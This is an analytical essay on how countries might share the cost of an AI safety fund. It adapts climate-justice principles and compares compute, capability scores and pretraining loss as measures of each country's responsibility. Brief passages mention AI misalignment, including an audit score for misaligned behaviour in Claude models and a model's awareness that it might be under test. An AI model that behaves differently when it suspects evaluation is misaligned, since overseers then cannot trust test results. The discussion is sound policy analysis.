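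Countries could then receive credit for help in kind. If the United States owed $3.3 billion and lent evaluators and chips worth $800 million, it would pay the remaining $2.5 billion in cash. Japan, with fewer chips to lend, might pay almost everything in cash. The parties would need an independent body to price the loans, because a country could otherwise shrink its bill by lending old chips and valuing them as new.

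## What would it mean to be responsible for AI risk?

A charge based on income falls on rich countries whether or not they helped to create the danger. The responsibility half of the index is meant to charge the countries that did. Baer and colleagues give two grounds for counting past emissions against a country. Emitters used up much of the capacity of natural sinks to absorb greenhouse gases, which left less for everyone else, and the gases also cause harm. Both grounds apply to the same tonne of carbon, but a training run might neither use up a shared resource nor cause harm.

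### Why polluters should pay

Shue argues that people should clean up their own mess, partly because this discourages messes and partly because it is fair. People who keep the benefits of an activity and impose its burdens on others without their consent take an unfair advantage. Those others may demand that the people who benefited carry extra burdens, at least large enough to cancel the advantage. The polluter-pays rule that the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, adopted in 1974 is weaker, since it only requires prices to include the costs of future pollution. A fee on new training runs would satisfy an AI version of the OECD rule. The index needs Shue's stronger rule because it holds countries responsible for what they have already done.

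Shue also separates responsibility from punishment. It would be unfair to demand double damages from people for harm they couldn't have avoided, but fair to expect them to repair it, because telling someone else to clean up the damage would treat that person as a servant.

American law has a similar rule for unusually dangerous activities. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, where whoever does it pays for any injuries, however careful they were. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would apply this "strict liability" to frontier developers whose models cause a catastrophe, so even a careful laboratory could be responsible. But all of these rules apply only after an injury, and most training runs haven't injured anyone.

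### What a training run leaves behind

Adding up past emissions makes sense because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a long time and every tonne does the same harm. Caney cites research suggesting that the sea will keep rising for more than a thousand years after greenhouse gas concentrations stabilize.

When a training run ends, the company can use the chips for other work, and nothing dangerous stays in the air. If the company deletes the model, that model can't hurt anybody. But the engineers have learned which methods work, and they take this knowledge with them when they change jobs. Even a company that publishes nothing shows its rivals what is possible when it launches a product. This knowledge may last as long as carbon dioxide, but it is harder to count toward anyone's responsibility, because safety researchers need much of it too.

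Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can run or modify the model. Nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Published weights are the closest thing in AI to carbon in the air because they persist and spread everywhere, but their risks don't add up the way emissions do. A second model adds little danger if an equally capable one is already available, and a model that was dangerous at release may become fairly harmless once defences improve.

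A successful model also encourages others to race. Investors want rival companies to match it, and governments worry about falling behind. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds. The experts could read one another's reasons and change their ratings. Competition that leads companies or states to release unsafe systems tied for the most severe risk. The panel gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths, within five years if no new precautions are taken.

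Responsibility for an AI race is hard to divide. According to Scher and colleagues, developers who fear a catastrophe but keep racing are stuck in a collective action problem, in which all would be safer if everyone slowed down but nobody wants to go first. Suppose there are only two laboratories, and either would stop if the other did. Each could end the race, so each is responsible for all of it, and their shares add up to 200 percent, whereas shares of emissions always add up to 100 percent. With ten laboratories, one withdrawal changes very little, so each can claim to be responsible for almost none of the race. Negotiators would have to pick a rule for dividing responsibility, such as assigning it to whoever started the race or whoever spends the most.

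### Is there a budget to use up?

AI's counterpart to the carbon budget could be the distance between today's models and models that nobody could control. If American companies had covered most of that distance, a latecomer told to stop could complain, as India can about carbon, that others had taken all the room. But each tonne of carbon Britain emits leaves less of the budget for other countries, while two laboratories can both reach the same level of capability, and the second may spend less because of what the first learned. The latecomer would have a better complaint if a treaty capped total compute, because the leaders' data centres would count towards the cap. The treaty would have created that scarcity, though, and its parties could change it by reallocating the compute.

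Another candidate is a budget of risk. Suppose the world would accept a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe, and each new generation of models carries a 0.1 percent chance. That allows about ten generations. But if seven pass safely, the risk from the eighth is still 0.1 percent, so the first seven have used up none of the budget. Carbon is different because emissions accumulate, and each one makes the next more dangerous even if it has done no harm yet. AI would resemble carbon in this respect only to the extent that published weights, knowledge and racing make each generation riskier than the last.

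There is no agreement on how much AI risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an unsolved question, along with how to track risk that builds up across the industry. Part of the difficulty is that some developers measure marginal risk, the danger a new model adds to what existing models already make possible. If ten successive releases each raise the danger by 10 percent, the total grows to about 2.6 times its original level, even though every developer can truthfully report a small increase.

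AI uses up some of the carbon budget through the power stations that supply its data centres. A climate index already counts those emissions, so including them in an AI index would count them twice.

### Risk without harm

Nearly everyone would say it is wrong to play Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger, even if the gun doesn't fire and the stranger doesn't wake. Philosophers disagree about why. Some think that risking a death is wrong because killing is wrong, and that a risk is worse when the harm it threatens is worse. Others think imposing the risk is wrong in itself, for example because it takes away the stranger's safe options or exposes them to a danger they would have refused. On either view, people whom AI developers endanger have a complaint even if nothing goes wrong.

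Both views could rule out ordinary driving, because every driver exposes pedestrians to a small chance of death. Driving seems acceptable because the chance is tiny and most people gain from roads. AI developers themselves give much higher chances of catastrophe. Scher and colleagues quote Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization. That figure is for AI as a whole, so a single training run carries only part of the risk. AI could also bring very large benefits, but most of the people who would suffer in a catastrophe have never agreed to the risk.

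If the danger from AI passes, the part of the debt that is compensation lapses, because there is no loss to compensate. Emitters can't make this argument, since warming is already doing damage, and Caney notes that some spending on adaptation is necessary however fast countries cut emissions. But while a danger lasts, those who created it can fairly be asked to pay for precautions such as inspectors and safety research, and a safety fund would divide this cost. A training run should count towards what is owed to the fund if its weights, methods or competitive effects still contribute to the danger. Charging for a deleted model whose methods nobody uses any more would be closer to a fine than to a share of the cost of precautions.

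It would also be a mistake to charge companies only after harm occurs. Suppose a training run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, so the expected damage is $1 billion. If the company has only $50 billion, its expected payment is at most $50 million, a twentieth of the expected damage. If everyone died, nobody would be left to pay. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making frontier companies collectively liable for catastrophic damage, partly to give them a reason to monitor one another. This would raise more money after a disaster but none before it. A charge in advance would pay for prevention, and the company would have no right to a refund after a safe year, just as a homeowner has no right to a refund of insurance premiums after a year without a fire.

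### Harm that has already happened

Privacy violations, discriminatory outputs and deepfake fraud already harm people every day, as Saeri and colleagues point out. The polluter-pays principle applies to these harms as usual, because there are victims and losses. But a fraudster can imitate someone's voice with a model far behind the frontier, and an employer can discriminate with simple software. A responsibility index based on these harms would measure who misuses AI, and it could look very different from an index of who trains the most powerful models.

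*Building an AI Superfund* (Frazier, 2024) suggests copying a Vermont law on climate damage. Vermont plans to bill large emitters for its costs from events such as the floods of 2023. Companies that emitted more than about a billion tonnes of greenhouse gases over some twenty years would each pay a proportional share. An AI version might charge laboratories for part of the public cost of cyberattacks traceable to their models. It might also charge large employers for the unemployment they caused by adopting AI quickly.

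Frazier admits it is "a big assumption" that the attacks can be traced. Caney describes the same difficulty with climate change. In one projection, the sea rises nearly two metres in Bangladesh by 2100, but human-caused warming would account for only 70 centimetres of that, and it is very hard to say what damage those 70 centimetres would do by themselves. An investigator would likewise have to estimate how many cyberattacks criminals would have carried out without AI. Caney answers that this difficulty makes the principle hard to apply precisely but doesn't make it wrong.

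### Those who benefited

Page (2012), in *Give it up for climate change*, argues for a different principle, that the states that benefited most from the activities behind climate change should bear most of the cost of preventing it. This principle still applies when the emitters are long dead, because their descendants enjoy the wealth. Shue compares a baby born in Belgium with one born in Bangladesh, who will probably have worse medical care and schooling because Bangladesh industrialized less. Frontier AI is too new for inherited benefits to matter much, since nearly all the people who built it are alive.

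The benefit principle is more useful where a risk has caused no harm. *Benefiting at the Expense of Climate Change* (Page, 2024) argues that the case for giving up a gain doesn't depend on whether anyone else became poorer. Suppose someone takes a neighbour's boat without asking, earns $500 from tourists and returns it undamaged. The neighbour has lost nothing but has a fair claim to the $500. But someone whose flat is warmed by heat rising from the flat below owes nothing, because the gain involves no wrong. Page concludes that existing private law gives no good basis for recovering climate profits, but that people have a moral duty to give up profits from wrongly exploiting the atmosphere. AI companies would have a similar duty only if it was wrong to expose people to the risk.

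Caney holds that people who cause harm they couldn't have foreseen should owe no more than they gained from it. Applying that limit to all AI developers would be far too generous, because a laboratory that lost money on a very dangerous model would owe nothing.

Users benefit from AI too, including many in poor countries. When rich countries say that the poor gained from industrialization, Shue replies that the poor had to pay for almost everything they received. That reply is weaker for a free chatbot, but a student's benefit from using one is tiny compared with the profits of the company's owners, and the development threshold would exempt the student anyway.

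### Who would bear it?

Before assigning responsibility to a country, negotiators would have to decide which people or companies to hold responsible. Ray, an Indian policy researcher, observes that the way governments measure emissions decides who appears responsible for them and is "highly political". The same would be true of AI risk. Suppose a laboratory in California trains a model in an American-owned data centre in Norway, on chips that an American company designed and a Taiwanese one made. The table shows where the responsibility would go in this case.

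| Responsible party | United States | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 100% | none |
| Chip designer | 100% | none |
| Chip manufacturer | 0% | Taiwan 100% |
| Cloud host, by location | 0% | Norway 100% |
| Cloud host, by owner | 100% | none |
| Investors | 70% | Japan 20%, Gulf states 10% |
| Users | 30% | India 30%, elsewhere 40% |

Developers are the obvious party to hold responsible, because they decide what to train and when to stop. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) quotes the law professor Anat Lior, who thinks frontier laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility but that companies hosting and deploying the models may deserve a share. Frazier compares the laboratories to car manufacturers, who are liable for defective cars but not for accidents that are entirely the driver's fault. International conventions on nuclear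 accidents generally put liability on the operator of the plant alone, so that victims don't have to work out which supplier was to blame. A similar rule for AI developers would put most of the responsibility in the United States and China.

Contracts could undermine a measure of each country's responsibility for AI risk. According to a summary of a model bill by the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies. If a treaty assigned responsibility according to those contracts, some of it could shift from the United States to Kenya when a start-up in Nairobi built an app on an American model.

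Chip makers and cloud companies supply the computing power but often know little about what their customers are training. Assigning responsibility to the country where chips are made would make Taiwan responsible for chips that foreigners designed and used. Assigning it to the country where the data centre is located would make countries reluctant to accept data centres, though they might also inspect them more carefully. With so many parties involved, each can blame another. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, describes an "accountability gap" in which each party can claim that the worst impacts are outside its responsibility.

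Investors profit from the risk and could have refused to fund it, so charging them would spread responsibility to everyone whose money was invested. Some of those people are ordinary savers who invested through pension funds and had no say in what a laboratory trained.

Governments can be responsible in their own right. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have an obligation under international law to regulate AI, and the experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed named governance bodies and developers of general-purpose AI as the most responsible. A government that subsidized AI or scrapped safety rules would add to its country's share of responsibility, even if the company involved was foreign. Subsidies can be measured in dollars, but nobody has a good way to estimate what percentage of the risk comes from repealing a safety rule.

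Charging publishers of open weights would move responsibility towards China, where DeepSeek and Alibaba publish many of their models, and away from American companies that keep their best models private. One reason for the charge is that nobody can recall weights once they are published. But it would discourage companies from giving away models that hospitals and universities in poor countries can afford to run.

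Assigning responsibility to users would spread it most widely and make the least sense for frontier risk. Saeri and colleagues count an actor as responsible for a risk if it can address the risk, ought to do so, and lets the harm happen by failing to. Most users cannot affect how a laboratory trains its models, and the experts judged them among the most vulnerable to the risks. The developer's home country seems the best single choice, because its government can make the company stop.

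### Credit for safety work and restraint

The climate index includes no separate credit for restraint. A country that burns less coal already has lower recorded emissions, and a laboratory that cancelled a training run would likewise have one fewer run on its record. Extra credit would count the same decision twice, and it might reward a pause that did nothing for safety because a competitor used the time to get ahead.

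Safety research has a better claim to credit, since a reliable way to detect deception in models, for example, could make every laboratory's models safer. But companies would also claim credit for work they would have done anyway, such as training a model to follow instructions, which makes it safer in some ways but also easier to sell. Suppose the United States has 70 percent of the responsibility and its companies earn a 20 percent reduction by relabelling ordinary research as safety work. The American total falls from 70 units to 56, and the world total from 100 to 86. Everyone else's combined share then rises from 30 to 35 percent, so even countries with no AI laboratories pay more as a result of the relabelling.

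Companies' public statements are not reassuring. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) searched documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of AI risks. Of the general-purpose AI developers among them, 85 percent acknowledged discrimination but only 15 percent acknowledged misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The sample excludes several leading developers that were not publicly listed. *Expert Assessment* reports that many large AI companies buy carbon offsets or renewable energy credits to present themselves as carbon-neutral, which is a closer parallel to buying cheap safety credits.

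Compulsory disclosure can do some good. *Unmitigated?*, by Saeri and colleagues, cites research finding that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8 percent relative to similar European companies after Britain required them to report those emissions. An AI treaty could require laboratories to report their safety work in a standard form and let outsiders check the results. The treaty could then count useful research as a payment in kind to the safety fund, without changing anyone's share of responsibility. Other countries would not have to pay more, and a company would have to convince the fund that its research was worth buying.

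## Can past frontier compute measure that responsibility?

If each country answers for the developers based there, the closest thing to its past emissions is the compute those developers have used to train frontier models. Negotiators would add up the operations in every frontier training run since an agreed start date and divide each country's total by the world's:

responsibility share = country's frontier training compute / world's frontier training compute

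Suppose American developers had used 8 × 10^26 operations and Chinese developers 2 × 10^26 (both invented figures), and nobody else had trained a frontier model. The United States would have 80 percent of the responsibility and China 20 percent.

Past frontier compute is an attractive measure because computing operations can be added up, as tonnes of carbon can. Only a few companies would have to report, and they know their own figures. A large training run also needs a large data centre, which is hard to hide.

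*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for risk" and recommends it for a more modest purpose, picking out models that deserve a closer look. If such a filter is wrong by a factor of three, inspectors waste time on a few harmless models, but the same error in an index could shift a large share of the costs from one country to another.

### How outsiders estimate training compute

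Most laboratories keep their compute figures secret from competitors, so the public numbers are mostly estimates. Epoch AI compiles a well-known set, and a few independent researchers publish their own.

One method estimates compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the length of the run and the fraction of top speed reached in practice. For example, 25,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running for 90 days at 40 percent of that speed, perform about 7.8 × 10^25 operations.

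Another method estimates training compute from the model's size and the amount of training data. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token (a short piece of text) for each active parameter (one of the model's numbers in use at a given moment), so the total is six times the number of tokens times the number of active parameters. When the developer publishes neither number, the estimator has to infer them, often from what the company charges customers.

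Vladimir Nesov, who makes such estimates, gives an example in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models had 650 billion active parameters and were trained on 120 tokens per parameter, which gives 3 × 10^26 operations. After new information from Anthropic, Nesov revised the guess to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or about 7 × 10^25 operations. Neither assumption changed by more than a factor of two, but the estimate fell to about a quarter of its earlier value.

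The number of operations a chip performs also depends on the number format. Chips can calculate with 16-bit numbers or less precise 8-bit ones, and they usually perform twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers. For Nvidia's Rubin chips, Nesov puts the ratio at 4.4. A company that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit on those chips could therefore record over four times as many operations in the same time, so a treaty would need a conversion rate between the formats.

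### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that outside estimates had typically been too high. Days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had put leading frontier models at roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

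An error that affects every country equally leaves the shares unchanged. But if estimators had overstated only the American total in the first example by a factor of ten, the true American share would be 29 percent instead of 80. Uneven errors are likely. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, believes the company trains more efficiently than its rivals. If he is right, estimators who assume average efficiency would overstate Anthropic's compute more than other companies'.

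Anthropic disclosed an upper limit on the compute used for most of its models, but not a total. Nesov thinks the statement is consistent with its largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. If eight smaller models took 5 × 10^25 operations each and one large model took 3 × 10^26, the large model would account for 43 percent of the total. The total would therefore depend heavily on a figure that nobody outside the company has.

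The disclosure also makes it hard to say which runs count as frontier training. Two frontier safety laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, set the threshold at 10^26 operations. An index with the same threshold would omit most of the year's Claude models. McCandlish says the rules did not cover the Hugging Face incident because they relied on this threshold alone. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering it to 10^25.

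Kaplan explains the low figures by saying that better algorithms, rather than more compute, have produced most of the recent growth in capability. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum essay, similarly guesses that algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 percent of AI progress. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. That developer's models could become far more dangerous while each added no more to its country's responsibility than the one before.

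Anthropic has an interest in these figures because it would owe less under a charge on compute if negotiators accepted them. But McCandlish expects the 10^25 threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, so the company is less likely to have disclosed them to escape regulation.

### The same capability for less compute

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The table applies this rate, and the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues cite, to a model that first took 10^26 operations.

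| Operations needed for the same capability | Sixfold a year | Threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| After three years | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

At the sixfold annual rate, a developer that matches the model three years later uses 1/216 of the compute, so its country takes on less than half a percent of the first country's responsibility. This may be fair if the second model adds little danger. Counting 10^26 operations in 2023 the same as 10^26 in 2026 is harder to defend, because the later run produces a much more capable model.

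The efficiency estimate also depends on the compute estimates. Epoch AI's researchers use the trend in capability and data on training compute to estimate statistically how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better efficiency. If outsiders overestimated the compute of newer models by more than that of older ones, efficiency has improved faster than the study found.

### What a count of final runs leaves out

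Before a company trains a model for release, its researchers run many experiments to find out what works. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. The compute used for these experiments is not part of a final training run, but the experiments produce the better algorithms behind much of the progress in AI.

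Compute estimates can also easily miss reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards success. Anthropic's figures include it, according to backslashN, but estimates based on the amount of text a model was trained on usually don't. Even when estimates include it, its operations aren't equivalent to those of earlier training. Epoch AI finds that reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning, turns compute into capability at a different rate.

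A count of training runs leaves out the compute used to run finished models. Running models was once separate from building new ones, but AI agents now help to build the next model. By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of its human researchers.

Counting all AI compute would be too broad. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's supply for research, training and serving customers, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A better starting point is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which estimates how much compute each of five frontier developers uses, including on rented chips.

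Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, makes compute an even worse measure of a model's abilities. Suppose an American company spends 10^26 operations on a model, and a company in Singapore copies much of its ability with 10^24. Singapore would have about 1 percent of the two countries' combined responsibility, even though the models have similar abilities. Adding the American run to Singapore's total as well would count that run twice. Distillation also happens inside companies, and Nesov suspects that Claude Opus 4.8 learned partly from the larger Mythos 5.

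Companies can also move compute to work that nobody is counting. In August, OpenAI restricted its most capable models, the Astra class, to more secure research environments. In the following week, the number of chips allocated to these models fell by 59 percent in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed. Larger allocations to other models offset about 85 percent of the decline. An index that counted only the Astra class would have shown a steep fall in compute when the total had hardly changed.

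Larsen and Dean offer a way to close most of these gaps. Each company would log all its chip use in chip-hours, and auditors would separate research on more capable models from other work. They think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried to cheat. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful cases as capabilities work, because missing some of it is worse than including too much.

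These logs would greatly improve measurement in future years. But responsibility concerns the past, and a company that starts its log in 2027 can't use it to show what its chips did in 2023. It would have to reconstruct earlier years from cloud bills and other old records, and some of the start-ups involved no longer exist.

Secrecy makes even good records hard to use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that when METR examined Anthropic's internal data, the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. A treaty body could read confidential figures and publish only national totals, but in a country with a single frontier developer, the total would reveal that company's figure.

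### One model in several countries

A hypothetical model takes 8 × 10^25 operations to train. Its French developer rents a data centre in the United Arab Emirates, filled with chips that an American company designed and a Taiwanese one made. Half of the developer's investors are American, 30 percent are French and 20 percent are from the Emirates. The table shows how much of the training compute would count towards each country's responsibility, in units of 10^25 operations.

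| Compute assigned to | France | Emirates | United States | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's home | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Data centre's location | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chip designer's home | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Chip maker's home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Investors' homes | 2.4 | 1.6 | 4 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 8, so any of these rules would work if everyone used the same one. If governments could choose, France would count by location and the Emirates by developer, and the world total would leave out the whole run. A report that added the compute of French companies to that of Emirati data centres would count the run twice.

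Assigning compute to the developer's home country still leaves difficult cases. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and an American parent company, under both Britain and the United States. Four of the 20 highest-scoring models in Epoch AI's data up to December 2025 came from Google DeepMind. If those 20 models had used equal amounts of compute, Britain's share would be 20 percent if Google DeepMind's compute were assigned to Britain, zero if it were assigned to the United States, and 10 percent if the two countries split it equally.

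Companies also move and change owners. If an American company bought the French developer, the developer's past runs might move to the American record or stay on France's. Production-based carbon accounting avoids this problem, because emissions from coal burned in Lyon stay on France's record whoever later buys the power station. Past compute could likewise stay with the country that hosted the developer at the time, which would give companies no reason to move to escape responsibility for past runs.

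### Why the exemption for poor people fails

The climate index assumes that emissions are proportional to income, so its 2007 figures count 79 percent of American emissions and 24 percent of Chinese emissions as responsibility.

Applying these fractions to the invented 80 and 20 percent shares of training compute leaves 63 units for the United States and about 5 for China. The American share of responsibility rises to 93 percent and the Chinese share falls to 7. The formula would exempt three quarters of the compute that DeepSeek and Alibaba used because most Chinese people were poor in 2005. Those people had no part in the training, and the exemption would mainly benefit the companies.

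In an extreme case, the world's largest AI laboratory could move to Fairland, where nobody reaches the threshold, and none of its later compute would count. Other laboratories would soon see the advantage of moving there.

Frontier compute doesn't rise with household income, so a responsibility measure for AI would have to count all of it and drop the exemption based on the development threshold. The threshold could still protect poor people by excluding income below it from the capacity half of the index.

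Dropping it creates a problem for poor countries that host a laboratory. If Fairland had 10 percent of the world's frontier compute and no capacity, the second edition's equal weights for capacity and responsibility would give it 5 percent of the burden. Its government would have to raise the money from people below the threshold or from the laboratory. Charging the laboratory directly would avoid this, but it would assign responsibility to a company instead of the individuals whose obligations the original index adds up.

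### Capability scores and counts of releases

A measure of what models can do would avoid the problem of efficiency altogether. Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI. Their method gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and predicts the model's score from the difference:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100 percent, and α controls how steeply it rises on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled and regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index includes the effects of reinforcement learning and can be calculated without confidential company information, but it reduces all of a model's abilities to one number. In the study, for example, Claude models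 did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that used images.

The scale has no natural zero, which is a problem for burden-sharing because shares depend on ratios. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty changes the ratio between two models but leaves all the predictions unchanged. The same kind of statistical fit yields three different ratios between GPT-5 and GPT-4. On Epoch AI's published scale, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-4 scores 125.8, so GPT-5 would carry 1.2 times as much responsibility. On the study's original scale, the scores are 2.65 and 1.60, a ratio of 1.7. The study also converts scores into the length of task that a model can complete, and GPT-5's task length is about 48 times GPT-4's.

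Negotiators could use the scores only to decide which models are frontier models and then count each country's releases. This method is simple and public, but the result depends on the cutoff they choose. In Epoch AI's data up to December 2025, 20 models score at least 144, and five of them are Chinese. Only 12 score at least 146, and none of those is Chinese. Raising the cutoff by two points, which is less than the uncertainty in a typical score, reduces China's share from 25 percent to zero.

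Companies also decide how to divide their work into releases. Between August 2025 and June 2026, six OpenAI models set a new record on Epoch AI's index, as did one from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. OpenAI could have lowered its count by releasing fewer, larger updates. A count of releases also leaves out models that a company keeps for itself. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's own version of the index, against 179.4 for its best public model.

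### Pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers compare their models by a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress in AI comes mainly from training better predictors of text. Unlike a benchmark, pretraining loss doesn't run out of hard questions. OpenAI published its own figures even though they help competitors judge its progress.

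Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures in reply and called loss an excellent research tool, but raised three objections to basing a limit on it. The first is that loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the clearest example, which is that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but very different capability scores. The table adds two more models from 机器之心's account.

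| | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model. An index that assigned more responsibility for a lower loss would also rank the two models in the wrong order.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, for instance by changing how it adjusts the model in the last part of training. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so the company would lose no sales. Capability scores are harder to fake because a company that weakens its product loses customers. The objection is weaker for existing models, since auditors could test the stored copies, but a charge on future models would give companies a reason to make their loss look worse.

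The third objection is about safety. If developers can't improve pretraining, they will rely on heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous because a flaw in one of the thousands of training tasks can teach a model bad behaviour. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 in Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 in Fable 5.2, the largest. Kaplan treats this result as preliminary, partly because Fable was the model most aware that it might be in a test. A charge based on loss would also push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, though less strongly than a limit would.

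Losses are also hard to compare between countries, because they depend on the test data and on how a model divides text into tokens (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Anthropic reports a loss of 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and OpenAI reports 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, but the companies measured different things, so these figures don't show that Anthropic's model is three times as good. A common test could make losses comparable if every laboratory, including the Chinese ones, agreed to run it, but negotiators still couldn't add the losses up.

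### Compute adjusted for efficiency

Adjusting compute for better algorithms keeps a quantity that negotiators can add up. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, they could multiply each run by six for every year since a base year:

adjusted compute = operations × 6^(years since the base year)

Suppose one country used 10^26 operations in 2023 and another used the same amount in 2026. Without an efficiency adjustment, they share the responsibility equally. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the later run counts 216 times as much, and the early country's share falls to 0.5 percent. At the threefold rate, its share is 3.6 percent, about eight times as large, so countries would have a stake in which efficiency estimate is used.

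The adjustment also favours early developers. A latecomer's run is more powerful partly because it uses methods they discovered, but the latecomer would carry nearly all the responsibility. Dividing the credit for those methods among countries would be much harder than counting operations.

No single rate is right for every run, either. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large runs far more than small ones. In an invented example, a new model design makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. A treaty that applied the large-run figure to everyone would assign too much responsibility to a university with a small model.

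Unadjusted compute from audited company records is probably the best of these measures for a safety fund, provided it includes experiments and reinforcement learning. Negotiators should still treat the result as a range. If auditors could establish only that China's share of this compute was between 10 and 25 percent, and responsibility had half the weight in the index, China's bill for a $10 billion fund would be uncertain by $750 million. Charging each country at the top of its range, then scaling the bills so that they add up to the fund's total, would give governments a reason to open their companies' records.

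## From what date should responsibility count?

Before auditors open a company's old records, negotiators have to agree how far back to look. In climate policy, a great deal of money depends on the start date. When Kingston wrote *Climate justice and temporally remote emissions* (2014), more than half of all carbon dioxide from fossil fuels had been emitted before 1990, about 80 percent of it by developed countries. Baer and colleagues do not count any of these pre-1990 emissions.

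The Greenhouse Development Rights framework counts responsibility from 1990 because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' panel of climate scientists, published its first report that year and made the danger widely known. It argues that earlier emitters had "usually (though not always)" acted in ignorance. Among the exceptions, the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide could warm the planet, some universities taught this in the 1940s, and President Johnson's administration studied the risk in the 1960s.

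Philosophers have suggested many other dates. Caney notes in *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change* (2005) that Peter Singer also chose 1990 and Eric Neumayer the mid-1980s. Axel Gosseries has considered dates from 1840 to 1995. Kingston concedes that any single date is crude, because people learned of the danger at different times.

### Blame and the bill

The argument for leaving out early emissions is that people shouldn't have to pay for harm they could not have foreseen. In Kingston's example, a hiker spits an orange pip off a mountain path and starts a rockslide. Nobody would normally hold the hiker responsible, because nothing suggested that the slope was unstable. Bell (2011), in *Global Climate Justice, Historical Emissions and Excusable Ignorance*, states the principle that people who are excusably ignorant of what their actions will cause should not be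 liable for the costs. The principle doesn't protect people who could easily have found out.

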